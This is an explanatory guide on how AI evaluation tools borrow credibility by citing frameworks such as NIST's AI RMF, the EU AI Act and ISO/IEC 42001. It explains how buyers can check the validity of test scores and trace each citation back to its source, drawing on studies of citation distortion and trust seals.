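# How AI Evaluation Tools Borrow Authority, and How to Judge Whether They Are Valid

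## What evaluation tools claim and what validity means

An AI evaluation tool is software, a benchmark or a service that tests an AI system and reports a score, grade or pass-or-fail result. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Vendors and researchers often present their tools as "based on", "mapped to" or "aligned with" somebody else's document: a government framework, a law, a technical standard or an AI company's published guidelines.

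Such a claim can be true but tell a buyer little beyond where the tool's categories came from. If the organization that issued the document never examined the tool, the credibility the tool gains from the citation is borrowed authority. Validity, a term from educational and psychological testing, means that the scores measure what the tool's maker says they measure. Only evidence about the scores can show whether they do.

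### From test item to grade

Most automated tools send the AI system a test item (a single question or problem), store the response, and use a scoring rule to turn it into a number. For a multiple-choice item, the rule compares the chosen option with the answer key. For an open-ended item, which has many acceptable answers, the tool's makers usually write a rubric that describes what a response must contain to earn each score. A person can apply the rubric, but more often a judge model does, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. The tool then combines the item scores and may convert the total into a grade. If a system gives acceptable answers to 180 of 200 items, it scores 90 per cent, and a tool with a pass mark of 85 per cent reports a pass.

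Somebody chose the test items, the wording of the rubric, the judge model and the pass mark. A buyer who sees only the result "pass" doesn't know what those choices were.

Many people rely on the results of tests they did not run. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) repeats a division of evaluation into four uses: engineers look for errors during development, decision-makers select a model, operators and regulators judge whether a system is ready for deployment, and researchers study what models can do in general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. Auditors and supervisors read them too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has given its examiners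 a framework for judging how banks use AI, with a section on testing.

### The documents that tools cite

In AI evaluation, a framework is a document that lists goals or practices for managing AI risk, usually without prescribing tests. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, divides the work into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's context and likely risks), Measure (testing and tracking) and Manage (acting on the results). *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that sets out these functions, warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST is now revising the framework, so citations should include the version.

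The EU AI Act is binding law that assigns duties to providers, deployers and others based on an AI system's purpose. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these high-risk duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A vendor who advertises readiness for them in late 2026 is therefore referring to obligations that have not started.

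The Act is accompanied by a code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The code was published in July 2025, and model providers may sign it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Of all the documents here, it comes closest to addressing validity. An appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Internal validity means, roughly, that a result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test set-up. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions.

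ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. An organisation can obtain certification, a formal statement by a third party that it meets the standard's requirements. According to Dhiman, accredited bodies issue certificates, typically for three years with yearly surveillance audits. A certificate covers an organisation's processes, so it is not evidence about a vendor's test scores.

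The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes lists of software risks, including a top ten for applications that use large language models. One entry is prompt injection, in which text inserted into a model's input overrides the developer's instructions. Each entry describes a risk and some ways to reduce it, but anyone testing for that risk still has to write the attacks and decide what counts as a failure.

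AI companies publish several kinds of guidelines. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a company wants its models to act. Safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Evaluation advice helps outside developers build tests for their own applications.

| Document | Binding? | Certification? | Prescribes a test? |
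|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | No | No | No; users choose metrics and thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems, not of evaluation tools | Requires qualities such as accuracy and robustness, with no fixed test or pass mark |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | No | Sets quality requirements for evaluations, with no fixed set of items |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Yes, of organisations | No |
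| OWASP lists | No | No | No |
| AI companies' guidelines | Not on outsiders | No | Some describe tests, mainly of the company's own models |

The last column matters most to anyone reading a tool's label. Branford and Kraft read the AI Act, which is binding law, as requiring benchmarks of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but even the Act leaves open which benchmark to use and what score is good enough. So the makers of an evaluation tool have to supply the tests themselves. They usually link each requirement in a framework or law to particular tests in the tool, using a table called a mapping or crosswalk.

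The NIST framework leaves a lot of room in how to evaluate fairness. Under Measure 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented", which almost any test with the word "fairness" in its title would satisfy. In its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST deliberately leaves specific metrics and their threshold values to human judgement, because the right choice depends on the system and its setting.

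NIST has since moved further into testing, which makes the phrase "NIST-based" harder to interpret. Its January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, offers voluntary practices for running and reporting tests. A second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST also has its own programme for grading models in select areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. A commercial tool does not become part of that programme by citing the risk framework, and readers need to check separately what NIST vouches for.

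### Reliability and validity

Nobody can observe fairness or safety directly, so test makers who want to measure them can only infer them from the answers to a test. Testing specialists call a quality of this kind a construct.

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes reliability as the consistency of measurements over repeated testing. Reliability also includes consistency between different scorers. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. NIST uses these terms somewhat differently. Its list of trustworthy characteristics includes "valid and reliable", which describes an AI system that performs as required in its intended use, rather than a test of that system.

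An invented example shows how a test can give repeatable results without being valid. A vendor sells a fairness test for language models with 200 prompts, each asking the model to comment on a job applicant. The score is the percentage of answers that contain no words from a list of insults. A bank runs the test on Monday and Tuesday, and a second team runs it on Friday. The model scores 100 each time, so the results are consistent across days and teams.

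The bank then takes 100 CVs and makes a copy of each, changing only the name, so that the originals suggest applicants from one ethnic group and the copies suggest applicants from another. The model recommends interviews for 60 of the originals and 40 of the copies. Its fairness score is still 100, because the word list detects only rudeness and the model is courteous to everyone.

The vendor's test is reliable but invalid as a measure of fairness in hiring. Its fault is construct under-representation, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes as a test leaving out part of the construct. This one leaves out nearly all of it. NIST's account of fairness covers discrimination, harmful bias, and the possibility that a system with balanced predictions is still inaccessible to people with disabilities. An insult count measures at most a small part of harmful bias.

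A vendor can end up counting insults without any dishonesty, because they are easy for a program to count. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or only a subset that is easy to measure. The International Network's guide similarly warns that automating scoring tends to favour qualities that machines can score easily over the one the evaluator cares about.

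A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the construct. Suppose a prompt includes a complaint letter, and the model quotes an insult from the letter to condemn it. Scoring by the word list would lower the model's fairness score because the answer contains the insult.

Reliability still matters. EBSCO, the research database company, gives the usual view that a test must be reliable before it is worth assessing for validity. If three runs on an unchanged model produced scores of 60, 75 and 95, a buyer could not safely conclude much from any one of them. But a reliable test can still be invalid, so a vendor cannot show validity with repeatability figures alone.

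According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the usual reference work on validity, validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores for a particular use, not to the test itself, and each new use needs its own support. In practice, as Herman and Choi (2012) explain in *Validation of ELA and Mathematics Assessments*, a test may suit one use and not another, and validity is a matter of degree. Three American professional associations in education, psychology and measurement produce the *Standards* jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, and a committee that AERA announced in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is preparing the next.

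A company that runs a customer-service chatbot might use the insult test to check whether a software update has made the model abusive. The score seems reasonable evidence for that, provided that the word list catches most of the abuse customers would recognise and the prompts resemble what customers write. But the bank wants to know whether the model treats job applicants equally, and the same score, from the same test and the same model, is close to worthless for that purpose.

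The same problem arises with capability tests. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a high score on a mathematics benchmark indicates an ability to solve mathematics test problems or a broader ability to reason. The broader interpretation needs much more evidence. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". Nobody can judge the validity of such an evaluation until someone states how its results should be interpreted.

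Branford and Kraft describe an approach by Wallach and colleagues that separates the steps between an idea and a number. It starts with a background concept, the loose family of meanings that people attach to a word such as "fairness". Somebody must then choose one explicit definition for the purpose at hand and build a measuring instrument to fit it before collecting measurements. The insult test skips the definition. It cites NIST for a respectable background concept and uses a word list as its instrument. The citation can do harm here because it makes the tool's documentation appear to contain a definition, so readers can easily overlook that one is missing.

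### What to ask, in order

The sequence matters, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** "Covers NIST's fairness category" is a claim about labels. "Shows that a model treats applicants equally" is a claim about the meaning of a score, and it needs far more support.
2. **Do the tests match the cited text?** The way to find out is to read the requirement next to the actual test items. A mapping table gives only their titles.
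3. **What evidence supports the score?** For the hiring claim, a comparison with paired CVs would count. A long list of customers would not.
4. **Who produced that evidence?** Independent validation comes from people who neither built the tool nor gain from a favourable result.
5. **Does it hold in my setting?** Good evidence from English-language customer service may be a poor guide to a model that screens job applications in Polish.

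## Why citing an authority persuades, and when trusting it is reasonable

To answer those five questions, a buyer has to read test items, ask the vendor for data and perhaps run a trial, which can take weeks. The phrase "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" takes a second to read and seems to answer several of them. Sociologists and historians described the appeal of this shortcut long before anyone sold AI evaluation tools.

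### Legitimacy, numbers and audits

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt some formal procedures because funders, regulators and the public expect a proper organisation to have them, even though the procedures do little for efficiency. Adopting them brings legitimacy (acceptance as a competent and responsible body), and with it money and a better chance of survival. The procedures often fit daily work badly, so managers keep the official structure for outsiders, let staff do whatever the work needs, and avoid inspecting the difference too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

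An evaluation tool can have the same gap, even if nobody lied. Its dashboard may have tabs labelled Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, while its test items come from whatever dataset the developers already had.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation of why institutions so often want a score. Experts who are securely trusted can rely on their own judgement, but officials who face suspicious outsiders turn to explicit numerical rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of Porter's cases, developed elaborate cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and interests challenged its projects. A compliance officer who has to defend a chatbot to a sceptical board is in a similar position. "It scored 92 on a NIST-mapped test" is easier to defend than "our engineers think it's fine", even if the engineers know more about the chatbot than the test shows.

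Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can rarely observe the quality of something like teaching or medical care, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling quality, looking for a written policy, a signature or a record of a review. Organisations learn to produce such records, and auditors increasingly check whatever leaves a record. A mapping table suits this kind of audit because every row has a requirement, a test and a tick, but it usually doesn't show whether the test measures fairness.

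Standards also gain and lose force over time, as Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein described in their review *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (2010). A standard grows stronger as laws, contracts and other standards come to depend on it, and weaker when users ignore it or adapt it to local habits. Both can happen without evidence that the standard works.

Branford and Kraft describe AI benchmarks that became standards in this way. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language that scores a model's answers with Perspective API, an automated rating service. Researchers came to accept it as the normal way to classify toxicity and built it into larger evaluation suites, despite its known biases and limited concept of toxicity. Perspective API is due to close. Branford and Kraft conclude that the quality of the measurements can't by itself explain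 the authority of benchmarks, since benchmarks have remained just as important as their flaws have become more widely recognized. A plainer reason they also give is that the field lacks a better alternative.

These accounts explain how a citation could persuade people when there is no evidence, but they don't show how often this happens. Cases where somebody counted help answer that.

### How repetition turns a guess into a fact

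Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a single medical claim through the literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, the main medical database, for English-language papers up to October 2007 that made statements about the claim. He found 242, linked by 675 citations.

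The four most authoritative papers with supporting data all came from one laboratory. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in tissue sections that typically contain thousands of fibres. Yet 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones.

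Authors also supported the claim by citing reviews, which cited other papers. Greenberg counted every chain of citations and found that 63 per cent ran through a single review article that contained no new data. He called this amplification, because support for the claim grew without any new evidence. Other researchers left out the critical findings, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

Some authors changed the claims they cited. One laboratory had written that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited that work when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine led to papers that contained nothing about it. Greenberg called these dead end citations. Three papers cited another study as confirmation even though it had found none of the precursor protein in three of five patients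 and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

Greenberg then simulated a version of the network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical papers available at the time. In this version, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. He also obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the claim, and eight contained the same kinds of biased or invented support.

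Greenberg studied belief in the claim and ran no experiments on its truth, so the protein theory could still be right. He also chose only one claim, so his figures don't show how common the pattern is in medicine, let alone in AI. But the same mechanism can operate in AI evaluation. For example, a vendor might write that its fairness test "draws on" the NIST framework. A consultant shortens this to "NIST-aligned" in a comparison chart. A bank then asks in its tender for "a fairness test that meets the NIST standard", and the vendor, seeing a stronger version of its own phrase, answers yes. Each writer has changed a few words, and no one has produced any data about the test. A tedious but reliable remedy is to follow the references back until one leads to a measurement.

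### What seals and certificates have been worth

A seal or certificate should be worth more than a citation, because an outside body has at least agreed to issue it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether this held for the privacy seals that websites once displayed to reassure customers. He compared the membership lists of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million of the most visited sites.

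| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to be untrustworthy. He attributes it to adverse selection, in which the businesses with the most to hide have the strongest reason to want a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and charged fees to the sites it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change anything.

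BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members did better. But with only three failures among 287 sites, the advantage was not statistically significant. In Edelman's table for the more complex sites, the estimate is in the opposite direction, although he writes that the result holds there too. The stricter programme also had trouble growing, as it built up a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones.

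TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings when an early version of the study circulated, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Another fair objection is that TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and did not limit spyware or the volume of email, so Edelman was using SiteAdvisor to test for things TRUSTe had never promised. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he is right, the objection gives people more reason not to rely on seals, because users were drawing a conclusion that the certifier had never checked.

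Edelman's paper includes a simple rule for deciding when a signal deserves any weight. A seal should raise a careful reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198). A shopper who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

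The rule also applies to framework citations. Suppose vendors offer 100 fairness tools, of which 30 are valid, and 80 per cent of both the valid and the invalid tools cite NIST. Then 24 valid tools and 56 invalid ones carry the citation. A buyer who picks at random from those 80 has a 30 per cent chance of getting a valid tool, the same as when picking at random from all 100. Real proportions may differ, but adding a citation takes a vendor so little effort that makers of weak tools have no obvious reason to leave it out.

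Certificates for management systems have a better record than the TRUSTe seal. ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its environmental effects, but doesn't specify how much it may pollute. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions and the possibility that cleaner firms are more willing to certify. So a certificate for a process can carry some information about results, but only about the average, and people living next to a particular plant would still want its emissions figures.

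### Legal and commercial reasons to cite a framework

Vendors also cite frameworks because their customers ask them to. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, although this finding is based on documents, not a survey of buyers. Some of the demand comes from legal advice. SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* quotes a recommendation that security teams align with the framework and "be ready to show regulators you've done your due diligence".

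In Texas, the framework can help determine whether a company is liable for misusing AI. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A violation that a company can't cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. However, a defendant isn't liable if it discovers the violation itself in one of several ways. One is an internal review process, which counts only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework.

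Following the NIST framework is not a defence on its own under the Texas statute, because the company must also find the violation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance as a separate ground of protection, but this goes further than the statute's wording, and a reader who relied on the firm's summary would overestimate how much citing NIST can help in court. A company can also be protected if it finds the violation through testing, including red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and the statute does not require it to follow a framework in that case. A test that exposes a real violation could therefore help a company whether or not the tool's maker cites an authority.

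Colorado went further than Texas in its 2024 AI Act, which offered a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law to repeal and replace that act. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* confirms that it drops the affirmative defences and the duty to maintain a risk-management programme. A vendor who still advertises the Colorado defence is therefore offering a protection that legislators have voted to remove. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by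 Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Businesses will probably keep citing frameworks after the defence is gone. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects them to go on using frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. That may be sensible legal advice. A company with good policies, clear responsibilities and careful records has something to show a regulator, and a tool that organises those records under NIST's headings may be worth its price for that alone. But the same company could be running the insult-counting test from the previous section, in which case the citation would help its lawyers without better protecting its job applicants.

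### When deference is reasonable

It can still be reasonable to rely on authorities, because nobody can test everything. Edelman used SiteAdvisor's measurements of half a million websites, rather than inspecting them himself, to show that people relied too much on TRUSTe. Similarly, a hospital couldn't validate every thermometer from first principles and still have time to treat patients.

Frameworks and standards are also useful for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) writes that NIST expects AI standards to help people agree on concepts and terms, give organisations with fewer resources a set of practices to start from, and allow people to measure systems in comparable ways. If two vendors both use NIST's account of fairness, a buyer can see that one of them tests for discrimination and the other does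 not. That comparison might take days if each vendor used its own terms.

Open consultation also adds knowledge, because a hospital administrator or a disability group may raise a risk during drafting that a vendor's engineers would never have thought of. The definition Lane uses requires a standard to have consensus and a recognised body's approval, which ought to filter out some eccentric ideas. But agreement is weaker evidence than a trial. Lane reports that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how far standards development advances innovation and trust, and that relatively few projects in the main international committee on AI standards have focused on measurement.

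Whether it is reasonable to defer to an authority therefore depends on the claim. It is reasonable when the authority is an expert on the question, has examined what the claim is about, and would lose something by being wrong.

Trusting an authority is reasonable only when its expertise matches the question. NIST's staff know a great deal about AI risk and measurement, so a buyer can reasonably adopt their list of what fairness covers. A software security specialist may know a lot about prompt injection but have no particular insight into hiring discrimination. When a vendor cites an OWASP list to support a general "trust score", it is relying on security specialists' reputation in areas where they never claimed expertise.

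Most framework citations fail the second condition. The AI RMF was published in 2023, so it cannot contain an assessment of a tool that a vendor released in 2026. Even a publisher's name on the cover can mislead. Lane's report appears in a NIST series with a NIST number, but its opening pages state that the contents do not necessarily reflect NIST's views and that mentioning a commercial product implies no endorsement. A vendor therefore can't gain NIST's endorsement by citing NIST, since even being named in a NIST publication doesn't confer it.

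An examination can also be too shallow to justify trust. TRUSTe did examine its applicants, but it relied mostly on what they reported about themselves. A buyer who hears that "independent experts reviewed the tool" needs to know whether the experts ran the tests and checked the scores or only read the documentation.

The third condition is that the authority stands to lose something if it is wrong. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. In the short run, a certifier earned a fee for a wrong approval and nothing for a correct refusal. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care, which would have reversed part of that incentive. An authority can also lose things other than money. A university group that publishes its data and puts its name to a finding risks embarrassment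 if others can't reproduce it, and an accredited certification body may risk its accreditation.

Few real endorsements fully satisfy all three conditions, so a buyer usually has to decide which parts of a claim to accept. The bank can reasonably take NIST's word that discrimination is a fairness issue, and a competent auditor's word that the vendor keeps proper records. But neither NIST nor the auditor has said whether a score of 100 means that job applicants are treated equally, so the bank cannot defer to them on that question.

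## First check: what the claim says and who stands behind it

The wording of a claim often indicates how much the cited body has done. A vendor can map its tool to the NIST framework in an afternoon without talking to anyone at NIST, but "tested by NIST" is true only if NIST ran a test.

### Eight common wordings

| Wording | What would have to be true | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
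| Inspired by | The makers took ideas from the document | The cited text, with a note of the ideas they used |
| Mapped to | Somebody linked particular requirements to particular tests | The full mapping table, with the version of the cited document |
| Aligned with | The tool is consistent with the parts of the document that apply to it | A list of the parts the makers followed and the parts they left out |
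| Compliant with | The tool or its maker meets every requirement that applies | A declaration that names the requirements, the evidence and whoever checked it |
| Used by | The named organisation uses this product for the advertised purpose | Confirmation from that organisation |
| Tested by | The named body ran a test on this version of the product | The body's own report, with the version, test and date |
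| Certified by | A third party found that the product meets stated requirements | A certificate with its scope and expiry date, and an entry in the certifier's public list |
| Endorsed by | The named body recommends the product | A public statement by that body |

A buyer can place any claim in the highest row for which the vendor can produce the document. The rows are only roughly ordered, since a famous customer may be weaker evidence about a tool than a well-documented mapping.

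Vendors can make the first three claims by themselves, and some do so carefully. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a set of checks for each stage of an AI system's development and maps them to the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. Catapang writes that the proposal "does not claim immediate empirical superiority over existing approaches" and includes a plan for testing it later. Readers can therefore see that the mapping is not yet backed by evidence.

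"Aligned with" is harder to define. The RAI Institute writes that its certification programme "aligns with and incorporates the concepts and approach of the AI RMF". PointGuard AI, which sells monitoring and red-teaming software, makes the more modest claim in *What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)?* that it "supports implementation of" the framework. Neither phrase specifies which parts of the framework the product covers. NIST says in its answers to common questions that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the framework's companion playbook as suit them, so a company could arguably describe its tool as aligned if it addresses a single item.

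A buyer can test the claim by asking about Measure 2.13, where NIST's framework calls for organisations to evaluate and document how effective their own metrics and testing processes are. Map 2.3 also includes construct validation among the things to document. A vendor that claims alignment with the whole framework should therefore have a document about how well its metrics work. If it has none, it has chosen the items that suited it, which NIST allows but the buyer ought to know about.

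The check implied by "compliant with" is often done by the product's own maker. In February 2022 NIST advised US procurement officials to accept "first-party attestation", a supplier's own declaration, that software follows NIST's secure development practices, unless the risk calls for a check by the customer or an outsider. Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) lists cost and the protection of intellectual property among the reasons. Secure development practices are fairly concrete, but "compliant" has little meaning for the AI RMF. According to the consultancy Nexurion's *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, the framework has no certification body, accredited audit or public register of conforming organisations.

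You can easily check a "used by" claim by asking the supposed user. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, told prospective clients that its technology was instrumental in several arrests in New York. When Haskins and Mac, reporters at BuzzFeed News, asked about this claim in 2020, the New York police denied using the technology in two of those cases.

The best examples of "tested by" claims come from face recognition, because NIST has tested these algorithms for years and publishes the results. ROC (2025), an American vendor, advertised its results in NIST's test of one-to-many identification, in which an algorithm searches a large collection for a face. It named the test, the type of photograph and the size of the collection (12 million records), so a reader can look the result up. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*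 (2026) describes a similar claim from August 2026, when the French company IDEMIA said it placed first in the scenarios that use police mugshots. The qualifiers in such claims still matter. ROC calls itself the number one *American* vendor, and its chart of results on profile photographs compares it with *Western* vendors.

Saying that a tool was tested on a university's benchmark is a weaker claim than saying that the university tested it. Clearview told the Atlanta police that it had scored 98.6 per cent on a test of a million faces, using MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark. The company told Haskins and Mac that neither the university nor any third party had verified the figure, and it declined to show them the results. Anyone can download a public benchmark and report a score, so the university's name indicated only where the photographs came from.

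### When the cited author is the company under test

A tool that cites an AI company's guidelines has an additional problem. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and, unlike NIST, sells a chatbot. Suppose a vendor sells a "safety test based on the Model Spec" and runs it on an OpenAI model. A high score would be useful evidence that the model does what OpenAI says it should do, but it can't show that OpenAI chose safe rules. If the vendor runs the same test on a competitor's model, some failures may only reflect a different policy on, say, medical advice.

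The company can also change the document. In an invented example, a specification has 50 rules and the tool tests each with four items, 200 in all. The model passes 170 items, or 85 per cent. Of its 30 failures, 20 come from five rules that it breaks every time. The company withdraws those five rules, and the vendor updates its tool to match. The unchanged model now passes 170 of 180 items, or 94 per cent. A buyer who compares the two scores would wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

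The people who apply a document can change too. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team. That team assessed whether OpenAI's models had reached the danger thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. After such a change, a vendor could keep citing the framework in the same marketing copy.

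Company guidelines sometimes reach a tool through a government document. A NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity lists a security framework by the software company Databricks among its example references, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. If a vendor maps its tests to that draft, some of the tool's "NIST" content may come from Databricks. That content may be good, but a customer using the tool to assess a Databricks product would want to know its source.

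A buyer of this kind of tool should ask for the date of the company document, a saved copy of that version, and a list of the items the vendor changed after each revision. The buyer also needs to know whether the company had any part in writing the test.

### Tracing a citation to its source

Most of the checking takes less than an hour and requires no technical knowledge.

1. **Open the cited document on its publisher's own site.** A news item or a vendor's summary isn't good enough. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* announces a second version of the framework. The page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, with news from April 2026, offers version 1.0 and a notice that a revision is under way.
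2. **Check the title, version and status.** The document may be a draft, or may have a new name. NIST's face recognition tests were called FRVT in 2021, and NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the agency has since split them into FRTE, for recognition, and FATE, for other kinds of image analysis. A profile of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure existed only as a concept note in April 2026, so a tool could hardly be compliant with it then.
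3. **Find the passage.** If the vendor cites an item number, read that item. If it cites the document as a whole, ask which page the claim rests on.
4. **Ask whether the body examined the tool.** The proof would be a report, certificate or list entry that names the product and its version.

For example, Redoubt Forge's vendor page *NIST IR 8596. AI Trustworthiness Measured with Precision* presents NIST IR 8596 as "a structured methodology for measuring and evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems". It attributes to the report a taxonomy of measures, including several for fairness, and describes a platform that tracks an AI system's compliance with them. The platform is still under development. On its about page, Redoubt Forge gives its location as Philadelphia and mentions a founder, but names neither the founder nor a legal entity.

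NIST gives IR 8596 a different title, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, the report provides guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and for using AI in cyber defence. Its main tables follow the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attacks that use AI. Fairness and explainability, which have their own steps in Redoubt Forge's account, are not among them.

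Redoubt Forge also gets the document's status wrong. It refers to requirements that a system can meet or fail, but Megas and colleagues label their text an "Initial Preliminary Draft" and describe it as still in development. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and after working sessions in April and May, NIST's project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now called *Cyber SI Profile*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Someone searching for the old name might think the project had vanished, so searching by report number is safer.

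The passage check also reveals another error. Redoubt Forge tells customers that measuring bias under IR 8596 also satisfies Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, which the company labels "bias assessment". In NIST's framework, Measure 2.6 covers safety, while fairness and bias fall under Measure 2.11. A customer who trusted the mapping would file fairness results as evidence of safety.

The planned product could still be useful. Redoubt Forge is right that several popular definitions of fairness can't all hold at once when groups differ in their underlying rates, and a tool that reported each of them separately could help a bank. But support for that approach would have to come from research on fairness. Redoubt Forge's *Where Security Is Forged* advertises an AI assistant that is trained on every NIST publication and cites a source for every answer. A prospective customer could start testing it by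 asking what IR 8596 is about.

### What NIST does and does not vouch for

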